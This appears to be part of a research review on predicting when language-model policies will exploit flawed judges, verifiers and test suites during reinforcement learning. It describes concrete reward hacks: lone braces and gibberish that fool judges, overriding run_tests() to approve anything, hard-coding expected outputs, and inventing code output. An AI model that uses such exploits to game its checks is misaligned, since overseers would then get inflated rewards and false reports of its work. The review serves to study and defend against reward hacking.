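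Chance can decide whether a second flaw reaches onset. The pair with acceptance rates of 61 and 90 percent appeared in two runs. In one, the first flaw reached onset at step 50 and the second at step 70. In the other, the second flaw had already disappeared from the policy's output, and only the first reached onset. In all six runs where Lyu and colleagues saw a later onset, the later flaw had the higher false-positive rate. To forecast the end of a run instead of its beginning, a developer should look at the flaws the judge accepts most often, including those that rank low on exposure.

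### Flaws that nobody planted

The planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, which is very different from normal training data. So experiments without planting are an important check, even though few of them measured exposure.

Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against the parent verifier and its more accurate descendant, which Lyu and colleagues later compared. The verifiers judged only answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Around iteration 450, the reward from the descendant suddenly rose while a stronger model's assessment of the answers fell. The policy had started to submit single symbols and long stretches of gibberish. Nothing similar happened with the parent, although it had done badly in static tests, where it accepted meaningless symbols in 24 percent of cases and gibberish in 21 percent. The descendant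 accepted symbols in 30 percent of cases and gibberish in 11 percent.

Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the parent. Lyu and colleagues' audit suggests another explanation, because it found that the descendant accepted the lone brace, one of the symbols the policy used, nearly five times as often as the parent did. Averaging over a family of symbols had hidden most of this difference. In Lyu and colleagues' own runs, the policy exploited the parent only in the one seed where the top exposure was high enough.

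The case also shows that a policy can find such strings without anyone planting them, and that a 300-step probe would have ended before it did. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes another case, in which ten runs differed only in their random seed. Five of them collapsed on competition mathematics, mostly into empty answers, and settled there within about 170 steps. Exposure before training would have been the same for all ten, so the developer could not have used it to predict which five would fail.

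A developer can calculate exposure only for flaws someone has thought to look for. The detectors that Lyu and colleagues used recognize 14 known families, and a stronger policy might find one outside that set. If a reliable gold reward is available, the developer can instead count every wrong answer the judge accepts, whatever its form.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used samples taken before training to forecast which programming tasks would reward wrong programs. Each task had about three original tests, which some wrong programs pass, and about a hundred extra ones. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the starting policy and measured what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. Zhang then trained the policy, which had 1.5 billion parameters, for 400 steps on 250 tasks in five runs, with the original tests as the reward. The share measured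 before training predicted well which tasks would reward programs that fail the extra tests. Ranking tasks by it gave a correlation of 0.80 with the share of such programs among those rewarded in training, and 0.81 and 0.70 in two other model families.

However, these errors did not become more common during training. Programs that failed the extra tests made up 14.5 percent of rewarded programs early in training and 15.2 percent late, which is within the noise. Their share did not grow in 800-step runs with the other two model families either, though one family had too few runs to rule out growth. Training on the original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points compared with training on the extra tests, but performance on new tasks differed by only 0.2 points.

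A simple count of rewards would not have predicted this result. The five runs rewarded 2,821 of these programs, or about 560 per run, which is within the range that preceded onset in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. The likely difference is that a lone brace works on every problem, so hundreds of rewards reinforce one string, whereas a wrong program usually fits only one task. In the largest cluster of errors, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. Correct programs also passed the tests and earned the same reward, so wrong ones had no advantage under GRPO. The extra tests were also imperfect, and Zhang could confirm only 48 percent of the 2,821 programs as wrong. A developer should therefore add up exposure over responses that share a reusable trick, not over all of a judge's mistakes.

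Zhang's audit also missed 74 tasks that looked clean in the first 16 samples but showed errors during the training runs. On hard tasks, the policy passed the original tests so rarely that a clean result could rest on a single passing program. The audit would still have been useful, because repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would have removed about half of the false positives.

Exposure does not measure how much damage a flaw will do. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) altered an exact arithmetic checker so that it accepted any answer containing a chosen word. With "Certainly", the policy learned to put the word in front of mostly correct working, and accuracy levelled off below what clean training achieved. With "python", it learned to write code it could not run and invent the output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The checker accepted both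 words every time, so the difference came from the behaviour that accompanied each word. They also found that accuracy could collapse completely even when the checker's initial false-positive rate was very low. A developer who has ranked flaws by exposure can check in the samples already drawn whether the responses that trigger each flaw are otherwise good.

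## Short training runs: what the first steps say about the rest

A short training run can show what a policy does once a judge starts rewarding it. An audit before training can rank the judge's flaws but can't show this. The developer trains for a few dozen steps against each judge, measures how much the policy has exploited it, and assumes that the judges exploited soonest will also be the worst ones later. Checking this assumption requires runs against several judges, logged from the first step and continued well past the point where a short run would stop. Wang's runs come closest to meeting these requirements.

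### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Some researchers expect the pace of exploitation to depend on how much stronger the judge is than the policy. Wang tested this against the alternative that the pace depends on the judge's own quality, regardless of which policy it grades. Wang trained two Qwen policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K with GRPO. Four judges graded both policies, three more graded only the smaller one, and an eighth graded only the larger one, for a total of 12 pairings.

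The judges were frozen and had no reference answer. Each judge was prompted to assess whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was its calibrated probability of answering yes. Each run lasted 150 to 250 steps, with 64 answers per step and no KL penalty.

Judges differ in how many wrong answers they accept before training, so Wang measured exploitation on a scale that corrects for this. For each pairing, Wang fixed the acceptance threshold at the start so that the judge accepted 80 percent of correct answers. The fooled fraction is then

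h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

where FPR is the current false-positive rate and FPR₀ is the rate before training. At h = 0 the judge accepts wrong answers as often as it did at the start, and at h = 1 it accepts all of them. In the pairing from the opening section, where the rate rose from 27 to 86 percent, h is 0.59/0.73, or about 0.81.

Onset is the first step at which h reaches 0.3 (0.5 in a stricter version) on two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average of h over steps 101 to 150. In the table, AUC measures how well the judge separated correct from wrong answers before training. The smaller policy started at 0.33 accuracy on held-out problems and the larger one at 0.61.

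| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC | Mean onset at 0.3 (step) | Plateau | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 12.9 | 0.989 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 14.0 | 0.975 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 17.0 | 0.965 | 0.43 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 17.2 | 0.853 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 17.4 | 0.816 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 18.0 | 0.980 | 0.47 |
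| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 18.7 | 0.834 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 22.5 | 0.654 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 23.0 | 0.673 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 34.4 | 0.802 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 44.8 | 0.414 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 49.4 | 0.374 | 0.33 |

A judge's quality, measured by its AUC, was a fairly good predictor of how deeply the policy exploited it. The Spearman correlation between AUC and the plateau was −0.69 (95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the policy exploited the larger judge less deeply, but size was a poor predictor across families. With the smaller policy, the Qwen, Llama and OLMo judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

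The size gap between judge and policy explained the results less well. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge is about six times the size of the smaller policy, while the 7-billion-parameter one is about five times the size of the larger policy. Exploitation started 2.6 times sooner in the first pairing and settled 0.40 higher, though it should have started no sooner if the gap determined the timing. Still, Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

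Each row of the table averages only two to four runs, all on one task with one recipe. The answer checker also made mistakes. Of 300 sampled answers that the judge had accepted and the checker had marked wrong, 17 were correct.

Wang discloses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments, calculated the statistics and wrote the manuscript. Wang designed and directed the study and reports checking every number and reading all the answer samples. Wang plans to release the code and step-by-step logs.

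### Accuracy looks healthy while exploitation begins

Accuracy can keep rising after exploitation has begun, so a developer who watches accuracy during a short run can easily miss the problem. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the accuracy of the answers sampled in training rose early. With the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, it rose from 0.24 to 0.39 by step 40, although exploitation had passed the lower threshold at about step 17. In 33 of 42 runs, the onset of exploitation came before training accuracy peaked.

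Wang traced most of this rise to what the paper calls sharpening. A policy that samples its answers at random makes more mistakes than one that always takes the most probable next word. Reinforcement learning makes the samples less random, so their accuracy approaches what the policy could already reach by always taking the most probable word. In the four rising pairings that Wang checked at step 50, sampled accuracy had risen by 12 to 23 percentage points, while accuracy with the most probable words showed no detectable change.

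Wang tested whether the judges caused the lack of real improvement by running the same recipe with a gold reward, given only for correct answers. After 150 steps, the larger policy had improved by 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), while none of the 12 judge pairings had gained more than 3.7 points on average at any check. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain even with the gold reward, so the judges can't fully explain its lack of improvement. The control had only two runs per policy.

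At step 50, however, the smaller policy had gained only 1.6 points more under the gold reward than under the 3-billion-parameter judge, with an interval from −3.5 to 6.8. A 50-step probe that measured only accuracy could not have distinguished a perfect reward from a judge that would accept 86 percent of wrong answers by the end. It would have detected the worst case, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, because sampled accuracy under that judge had already fallen by 11 points.

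### How a 50-step probe would have done

The false-positive rate gives a much earlier warning. All 12 mean onsets at the 0.3 threshold fall within the first 50 steps, so we can check whether a 50-step probe would have ranked the pairings correctly. Wang did not make this comparison. The figures below are after-the-fact calculations from the averages in the table.

Across the 12 pairings, onset and plateau have a Spearman correlation of −0.89, meaning that pairings with earlier onset tend to have deeper exploitation. The correlations with plateau are weaker for the judge's AUC and its false-positive rate before training, at 0.69 and 0.64 in absolute value. Leaving out the two pairings with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which are far from the rest, lowers the absolute correlation to 0.81 for onset and 0.45 for AUC. The pairings in the opening section, where onset predicted the plateau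 poorly, are exceptions, and onset is a better guide to depth than they suggested.

A developer usually has one policy and wants to choose a judge for it, and onset's advantage over AUC is smaller in that case. Across the seven judges used with the smaller policy, the correlation with the plateau has a magnitude of 0.96 for onset and 0.89 for AUC. Across the five judges used with the larger policy, the magnitudes are 0.80 and 0.70. With so few judges, the difference would disappear if one or two pairs of adjacent judges swapped ranks.

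Onset loses its advantage over AUC when the outcome is the accuracy lost by step 150. For the smaller policy, the correlation with lost accuracy is 0.89 for onset and 0.93 for AUC. For the larger policy, it is 0.70 for onset, while AUC ranks all five judges correctly. Some of the accuracies differ by less than the measurement error, so AUC may not be the better predictor. But for a developer who cared only about accuracy, the short probe would have been no more useful here than a static test on the policy's own answers.

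These correlations are not a held-out test. The onset and the plateau come from the same runs, so anything peculiar to a run, such as a lucky early discovery, affects both. A real probe would be a separate run, and its result would have to predict a new one. Also, the threshold was originally 0.5, and Wang moved the emphasis to 0.3 after seeing that 0.5 lay just above the plateaus for the 7-billion-parameter judge.

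Part of the agreement also follows from the definitions. Suppose that h approached its plateau at the same exponential rate in every run. A run with a plateau of 0.37 would then take about 4.5 times as long to reach 0.3 as one with a plateau of 0.99, because 0.3 is much closer to the lower plateau. In the table, the latest onset is 3.8 times the earliest, so differences in plateau alone could produce most of the differences in onset. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to rank judges, but it means that onset and plateau are not independent.

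A single short run would also be noisier than these averages. In Wang's fitted model, repeated runs of the same pairing typically differ in onset by about 25 percent. Five pairings have mean onsets between steps 17.0 and 18.7, so one short run of each would order them almost at random, even though their plateaus range from 0.82 to 0.98. With the 7-billion-parameter judge and the smaller policy, about half of runs would not reach onset by step 50, but the developer would still be right to rank that judge among the safest.

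The probe would have been much worse at forecasting the level of exploitation. Wang also calculated h on 324 problems that both policies had got wrong in every sample before training. For the smaller policy, h averaged 0.66, 0.49 and 0.12 over the first 50 steps with the Qwen judges of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, respectively. Over steps 101 to 150, it averaged 0.98, 0.83 and 0.37. The judges stayed in the same order, but exploitation of the 7-billion-parameter judge tripled. A developer who had accepted that judge because the policy fooled it on only 12 percent of the available room would have greatly underestimated later exploitation.

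### A predictor that did not hold up

Wang's own attempt at forecasting shows that a good correlation found after the fact can weaken quickly. Wang screened eight candidate predictors, all measured before training, and three simpler baselines on the first eight pairings. The best predictor was the calibration slope, which describes how steeply the chance that an answer is correct rises with the judge's raw score. Its correlation with the plateau was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC.

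Wang then recorded a cryptographic hash of the predictor and its fitted line, so that any later change could be detected, and trained the smaller policy against three judges from outside the screening. Four 200-step runs against each judge gave plateaus of 0.67, 0.85 and 0.99. The calibration slope ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, and AUC ordered all three correctly. The slope's plateau forecasts were off by 0.19 on average, and AUC's by about 0.10.

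Wang reasonably calls the test inconclusive, since a random ordering of three judges is perfect one time in six. The slope's earlier correlation was probably inflated because the slope was the best of several candidates on a small sample, and it failed on a comparison between families, where judges use different scales for their raw scores. Onset would have ordered the three new judges correctly, but so did AUC, so this comparison can't show that a short run adds anything. Onset's correlation of 0.89 has not yet been tested blind, just as the slope's 0.95 had not been before this test.

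### Divergence at onset and its best-of-n equivalent

KL divergence gives a rough way to judge whether a developer could have found the same exploitation by best-of-n sampling, without training. When h reached 0.3, the smaller policy had moved 5.0 to 7.3 nats from its starting point under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. The larger policy had moved 13.5 to 15.8 nats under the 7-billion-parameter one, though Wang has this measurement for only two of the four runs.

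For large n, best-of-n has a divergence of about log n − 1 (derived in the theory section), so the equivalent n for a divergence D is about e^(D + 1).

| Pairing | Divergence at onset | Equivalent n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, Qwen2.5 3B judge | 5.0 to 7.3 nats | about 400 to 4,000 |
| 1.5B policy, Qwen2.5 7B judge | 13.5 to 15.8 nats | about 2 to 20 million |

By this measure, a best-of-16 probe, at 1.84 nats, falls far short of onset for either judge, and no practical probe reaches onset for the stronger judge. But these figures don't show how many samples a probe needs, because Gao and colleagues found that training uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain or damage.

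In this setting the mismatch may be extreme. Suppose the smaller policy always gets a certain problem wrong, and the 3-billion-parameter judge accepts each answer at its initial rate of 27 percent. The judge would then accept the best of three answers 60 percent of the time, at a divergence of only 0.43 nats. That exceeds the 49 percent that corresponds to h = 0.3. Real answers to one problem resemble each other, so reaching 49 percent would take more than three, but surely not 400.

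The 7-billion-parameter judge would also cross at n = 3 under the same assumption, even though training took more than twice as many steps to reach that point. Best-of-n would find wrong answers that fool either judge almost immediately. But it would not measure how readily the policy learns to write such answers across all problems, which was the main difference between the two judges in training.

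### Warning signs in a policy that is not yet exploiting

Wang's judges accepted between 16 and 56 percent of wrong answers before training, so the policies had many errors to exploit from the first step. When a judge's flaw is rarer, a short run may show no exploitation. Two groups have looked for signs that appear before exploitation does, both in coding tasks judged by flawed test programs rather than a model.

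Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete set with three deliberate weaknesses. One weakness let a program pass a test by returning an object that compared as equal to anything. A complete set of tests served as the gold reward. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it passed at least 80 percent of the incomplete set and at most 10 percent of the complete set.

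At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of hacked programs and asked three questions about each. Does this program solve the task? Would it pass a limited set of tests? Is there a specific mechanism that would let it pass the tests but fail the task? Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score, named after the paper's title, is the share of hacked programs on which the model got at least 4 for all three answers.

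The model first passed the researchers' threshold for assessing correctness at about step 27, then for predicting what the tests would accept at about step 47, and then for explaining the exploit at about step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least 25 percent of answers at two checks in a row, began at about step 164. The combined score crossed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier, near step 124.

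The most useful result for a developer is that a high PRIME score can identify checkpoints where hacking is about to rise, even if they rarely hack yet. Beigi and colleagues sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by their current hacking rate and their PRIME score. Among checkpoints with hacking below 5 percent, those with a low score had a hacking rate of 5 percent 20 steps later, while those with a high score had reached 37 percent. Checkpoints that were already hacking in 15 to 30 percent of answers but had a low score reached 25 percent, so a developer who looked only at current hacking rates would have ranked these last two groups in the wrong order.

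Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are very similar, so 200 of them contain much less information than 200 separate runs would. The researchers also call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, meaning they did not fix it in advance for forecasting. Even with a perfectly reliable 40-step warning, a 50-step probe would have been too short in this experiment, because at step 50 the model could not yet explain the exploits. Forecasting what happened at step 164 would have required a run of about 125 steps.

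A high score is also ambiguous. When the researchers switched a model that was already hacking to the gold reward, its hacking rate fell from 40 percent to 3 percent, but its score stayed at about 0.73. Once they restored the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps. A checkpoint with a high score that rarely hacks may therefore be about to start hacking, or may have stopped because hacking no longer increases its reward. In either case, the score indicates that the model would quickly exploit a flawed judge.

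Beigi and colleagues report an even earlier signal in the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while reading the question). But they found the relevant patterns using labels from step 200, when hacking was already common, and a developer with only a short run would not have a checkpoint that late. The questions also require examples of hacked programs, so this method, like an exposure audit, covers only known exploits.

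### Estimating the probability of a rare exploit

In 2026, the research group EleutherAI tried to measure exploitation while it was still too rare to observe by ordinary sampling. It used importance sampling, which makes a rare event more frequent and then corrects the estimate to account for this. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model, called the donor, on programs that exploited flawed tests. They had the donor write the first words of its reasoning, gave those words to the model under study, and counted how often that model went on to write an exploit.

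Each exploit is then weighted by the studied model's probability of writing the opening, divided by the donor's. If the donor writes an opening once in 100 attempts and the studied model writes it once in 100,000, each exploit that follows counts as a thousandth of one. Averaged over enough openings, this gives the correct probability. In practice, the sample can miss the openings that matter most, which makes the estimate too low.

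At the first checkpoint, the model exploited the tests in about 3 of every 10,000 answers, but the estimated rate was 3 in a billion. Over the early checkpoints, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. They became accurate only after exploits were common enough to count directly.

An error of this size could make a dangerous run look safe. A 300-step run with 256 answers per step produces 76,800 answers. At the true initial rate, about 22 of them would contain an exploit that training could reinforce, even if the rate never rose. At the estimated rate, the expected number would be 0.0002, so a developer would reasonably conclude that the policy would never encounter the flaw.

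EleutherAI found a likely explanation in the models' reasoning. The reasoning behind three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6, and 62 percent of those at checkpoint 15, contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". These exploits came from ordinary attempts that happened to trigger a flaw. By checkpoint 44, only 17 percent lacked such words. Openings about cheating therefore led the estimate away from how exploits arose. Beigi and colleagues saw a similar change in their model's reasoning about hacked programs. At step 40, the reasoning contained arguments that the program was correct in 82 percent of cases, but by step 200 this had fallen to 14 percent. In either setting, a developer reading a short run's output for signs of intent would probably miss early exploits.

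The trend in the estimates was more informative than their level. EleutherAI fitted a line to each estimate over the first few checkpoints, up to about step 14, and used its slope to predict whether that kind of exploit would ever exceed 10 percent of answers. Six of the 16 cases did, and the slope separated them perfectly from the other ten. With openings from a donor of another model family, the slope had an AUC of 0.82, and with openings written by a prompted Claude model, it did no better than chance.

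The researchers warn that the task was too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had not trained on exploits, and only two came from the model that had, so a method could succeed by recognizing the kind of training. They also used supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits instead of reinforcement learning, partly because its learning curve was more predictable. In a real run, a policy has to find the exploit itself, and chance plays a larger part.

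A developer might instead forecast the later policy as a whole. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extends a straight line through the scores that two checkpoints give to each possible next token. On four sets of mathematics and coding problems, the extrapolated model averaged 46.7 percent, against 44.8 percent for a model from real training. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that early checkpoints can predict late gains. A developer could in principle score the extrapolated policy's answers with the judge and check them for exploitation. But neither experiment involved an exploitable judge, and a straight-line extrapolation cannot predict a sudden change like the burst of gibberish that Huang and colleagues saw around iteration 450.

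### When the early ranking does not last

Nobody appears to have published the direct test, which would be to run a deliberately short probe against several judges, record their ranking, and then carry out the full runs. The closest study is *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), by Wang, Du and colleagues (a different Wang). They trained a Qwen and a Llama policy, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters, against a Qwen and a Llama reward model. Both reward models had an accuracy of 0.798 on held-out comparisons. They ran each combination of policy and reward model three times for 600 steps with a KL penalty, and used two larger reward models to supply the gold reward.

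The researchers measured what share of the rise in proxy reward had no matching rise in gold reward. Zero means the whole gain was real, and a negative value means gold reward rose more than proxy reward. They measured this share at 4 nats of divergence and again at the end. In a pilot run, the policy had passed 4 nats before its first scheduled check.

| Policy | Reward model | Unmatched share at 4 nats | Unmatched share at step 600 |
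|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen | Llama | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.17 | 0.66 |

At 4 nats, the Llama reward model looked clearly better for both policies, and the 95 percent intervals did not overlap. By step 600, it was slightly behind with both. A developer who stopped at 4 nats would have had strong statistical grounds for choosing the Llama reward model but would have gained nothing from that choice. The early results did correctly show that the Llama policy would end up with more unmatched reward than the Qwen policy, but that doesn't help in choosing a judge.

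In the first run of the Qwen policy with the Qwen reward model, the unmatched share was only 0.07 at step 50 but reached 0.39 by step 600. Gold reward rose until about step 370 and then levelled off. In Wang's experiments, the policy had little room for real improvement and there was no KL penalty, so exploitation dominated from the start. This may explain why the first 50 steps were informative in Wang's experiments but misleading in the Qwen run. While a policy can still improve easily, a short run mostly measures how well the judge rewards real improvement.

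Wang, Du and colleagues also used short pilots to choose settings, which is a small practical test of probing. They wanted a length penalty that would keep responses near their original 240 tokens. In 150-step pilots, the chosen penalty gave an average of 230 tokens. But the policy kept adapting to the penalty after that, and in the full runs the average had dropped to 152 tokens by step 600. When other language models compared the final responses with the starting policy's, they preferred the final ones less often than they did for runs without a penalty.

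A short run that shows no exploitation is even harder to interpret. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics for 100 steps against a judge their company had built, and saw no sign of exploitation. When they trained only on problems the policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average 28 percent chance of being correct, but only 17 percent were. Lyu and colleagues found that flaws spread on hard problems. The policy still improved in this second experiment, but 100 steps can't show whether it would eventually have learned to exploit the judge's overconfidence.

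Wang's logs could supply a better test of short probes without new training. For each pairing, a researcher could use the first 50 steps of one run to rank the judges, then compare that ranking with the plateaus of the other runs. Using separate runs would remove the effect of random variation that influences both onset and plateau within a run. The test would still cover only one task and one training recipe, and the researcher would need to set the ranking rule before looking at the plateaus.

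## Small runs used to simulate larger ones

A developer can train a smaller policy for the full length of a run instead of cutting the run short. A small policy takes little enough compute to train ten times, and the logs record when exploitation starts and how it spreads from one prompt to others. The developer can then use those logs to simulate the training of a larger policy.

Deng and colleagues built such a simulator, SimHack, for policies that learn to write code. Their main experiment uses 992 programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The prompt includes the name of the function that will check the solution, run_tests(), but not its code. A policy can therefore earn a passing reward by writing its own version that approves anything. In a smaller experiment, the reward depends only on the examples printed in the prompt, so a policy can hard-code the expected outputs.

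### Simulating a run batch by batch

In *Simfluence*, Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) had already simulated ordinary fine-tuning. They predicted a model's error on one test example from which training examples the model saw and in what order. Each training example could multiply the error by some factor, shift it by a fixed amount, or both. If two examples each halve an error of 100, the first removes 50 and the second 25, so an example's effect depends on when it comes.

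SimHack applies the same two kinds of change to a policy's behaviour. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities that a response is correct, a hack (a response that exploits the loophole) or neither. The starting probabilities come from responses the larger policy writes before training. SimHack then alternates between sampling and updating.

It takes the prompts that the recipe schedules for that step and samples a set number of responses to each, usually 16, from the stored probabilities. It scores each response relative to the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does.

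To update, it uses two running totals for each prompt, one for hacking and one for correct responses. Both start at zero and record how far training has shifted that behaviour. Each step changes a total as follows:

new total = (1 + ηA) × old total + ηb

Here η is the learning rate, and A and b summarize the batch's influence on this prompt and behaviour. The multiplicative term A speeds up or slows down a change already under way. Only the additive term b can start one, because A times zero is zero. The full version also smooths the updates over several steps.

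Adding 1 to the hacking total multiplies the odds of a hack, relative to "anything else", by about 2.7. Suppose a prompt starts with 1 percent hacks, 10 percent correct responses and 89 percent "anything else", and only the hacking total changes. Totals of 2, 4 and 6 give hacking rates of 7, 36 and 80 percent. Even when the total rises steadily, hacking can therefore be hard to notice for a while and then seem to increase suddenly.

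A hack on one problem can also make hacks on other problems more likely. With 992 prompts and two behaviours, there are nearly four million possible influences of each kind, far too many to estimate separately from ten runs. Deng and colleagues give each combination of prompt and behaviour two short lists of numbers, one for how strongly it affects other combinations and one for how strongly it responds to them. To calculate the influence of one combination on another, they multiply the first combination's effect list by the second's response list, entry by entry, and add the results.

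They choose these numbers to make the behaviour logged in the small runs as probable as possible, then freeze them. To forecast a larger run, they simulate it 100 times from the larger policy's starting probabilities and the planned recipe. Onset is the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks. The simulator samples responses at random, so the 100 simulations produce a distribution of onset steps.

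### The test on a larger policy

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen policy, all with the same recipe. They then used it to forecast the results of eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The recipes differed in prompt order, learning rate or number of responses per prompt. The researchers also trained the larger policy ten times with each recipe, but gave SimHack no data from those runs.

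As a baseline, they split each recipe's ten real runs into two groups of five and used one group's median onset to predict the other's. They repeated this with 100 random splits and scored SimHack against the same held-out groups.

| Forecast | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across the eight recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack, fitted to ten small runs | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the recipe itself | 23.5% | 0.67 |

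SimHack, a simulator fitted to a smaller policy, can predict better than real training because it can average over 100 simulated runs, while the baseline is a noisy median of five real runs. The five held-out runs used for scoring are also noisy, which affects both methods' scores, but the baseline's score also includes the noise in its own prediction.

One recipe, with a lower learning rate, has zero error for both methods. Probably none of its runs reached onset, and the researchers record the last step as the onset for such runs. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 percent, and SimHack is closer on six of the remaining seven. If the recipe ranked last in both the forecasts and the real runs, leaving it out would lower the rank correlations to roughly 0.78 and 0.50.

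SimHack had almost no advantage in predicting early onsets, which matter to a developer who wants to stop safely. The researchers also forecast the step by which a fifth of runs would have reached onset, and penalized late forecasts four times as heavily as early ones. The average penalty was 0.079 for SimHack and 0.083 for five real runs. With 32 responses per prompt, SimHack's penalty was nearly four times as large as the baseline's.

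### How much a single run can mislead

The baseline's errors give a rough idea of how much onset varies when only the random seed changes. If onsets follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of about 45 percent across individual runs would make the medians of two groups of five differ by 27 percent on average. With that much variation, if two recipes typically reached onset at steps 100 and 150, comparing one run of each would put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Comparing medians of five runs each would do so slightly more than a tenth of the time.

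On the same assumption, a forecaster who knew every recipe's true median would have missed the held-out medians by about 19 percent. SimHack's error was smaller, so luck probably helped it. The comparison is good evidence that five runs predict onset poorly, but it can't establish that SimHack is twice as accurate as retraining.

The step at which exploitation begins also varies between runs against AI judges. Wang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy four times against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Exploitation passed the stricter threshold at steps 51, 88 and 90 in three runs and had not passed it by step 150 in the fourth. A developer who ran only one probe could have gotten any of these results. Measuring each run more carefully would not remove this variation, because the policy developed differently each time.

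### Choosing an order for the prompts

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to look for safer training. They designed several prompt orders by hand, selected the four that looked most promising in simulation, and trained the policy with them. For comparison, they trained it with a random order and with three simple rules: the most hackable prompts first, the most hackable prompts last, and the easiest prompts first.

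On average, onset came 96.6 percent later with the four selected orders than with the four comparison orders, so the policy could train for almost twice as long before hacks became dominant. The share of correct, unhacked responses before onset was also 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. This is a substantial gain for a developer who is prepared to stop training before onset, but the policy can still learn to exploit the loophole.

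Simulated and real onset had a rank correlation of 0.79 across the eight orders. This is less informative than it sounds, because a simulator that correctly put the selected four after the comparison four but ranked the orders within each group at random would still average 0.76. The researchers also don't report training with the hand-made orders that SimHack rejected, so part of the delay may come from good manual design that would have worked without a simulator.

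Training on the easiest problems first led to earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems are left until late in training, when correct responses to them are rare and so offer hacks little competition. Sampling more responses per prompt also led to earlier onset, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack.

SimHack can also identify the prompts whose hacks have the strongest additive effect on other prompts. In the experiment with printed examples, the top prompt was a problem about colouring a grid, where the policy had hard-coded the answers to three examples and returned zero for everything else. Such hard-coding was much rarer at the start than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, but it came to dominate training.

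### Why more hacking at the start did not mean earlier onset

In these experiments, a policy that hacked more often before training could take much longer to reach onset than one that hacked less. SimHack's arithmetic suggests that one reason is that the starting rate affects timing less than the learning rate does. Under the same steady push, a prompt needs a hacking total of 4.6 to reach 50 percent if it starts at 1 percent, and 3.9 if it starts at 2 percent. Doubling the starting rate shortens the time by only 15 percent, while doubling the learning rate shortens it by about half. More hacks in the early batches would also strengthen the push, so the real reduction from a higher starting rate is larger, but a change of recipe could easily outweigh it.

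Correct responses can also slow the learning of a hack, because GRPO gives the hack less credit when many of the other responses to the same prompt succeed. Hacking may therefore increase slowly in a policy that hacks often but also solves many problems.

Policies also differ in how readily hacking spreads between problems. In supervised fine-tuning experiments in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, the GPT-OSS models generalized a tendency to hack across coding problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did.

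This is consistent with Lyu and colleagues' success in using exposure to rank flaws within a run. Those flaws share one policy, learning rate and set of prompts, so differences in starting frequency matter more. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) also found a clear effect when they changed only the frequency. They fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks, and then trained them with GRPO. All three models started hacking latest with the 5 percent mixture.

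Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested much lower frequencies. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word in each run. Each run had 100 steps of 128 responses.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories at the start | Step at which half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
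| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | after 100 (48% at step 100) |

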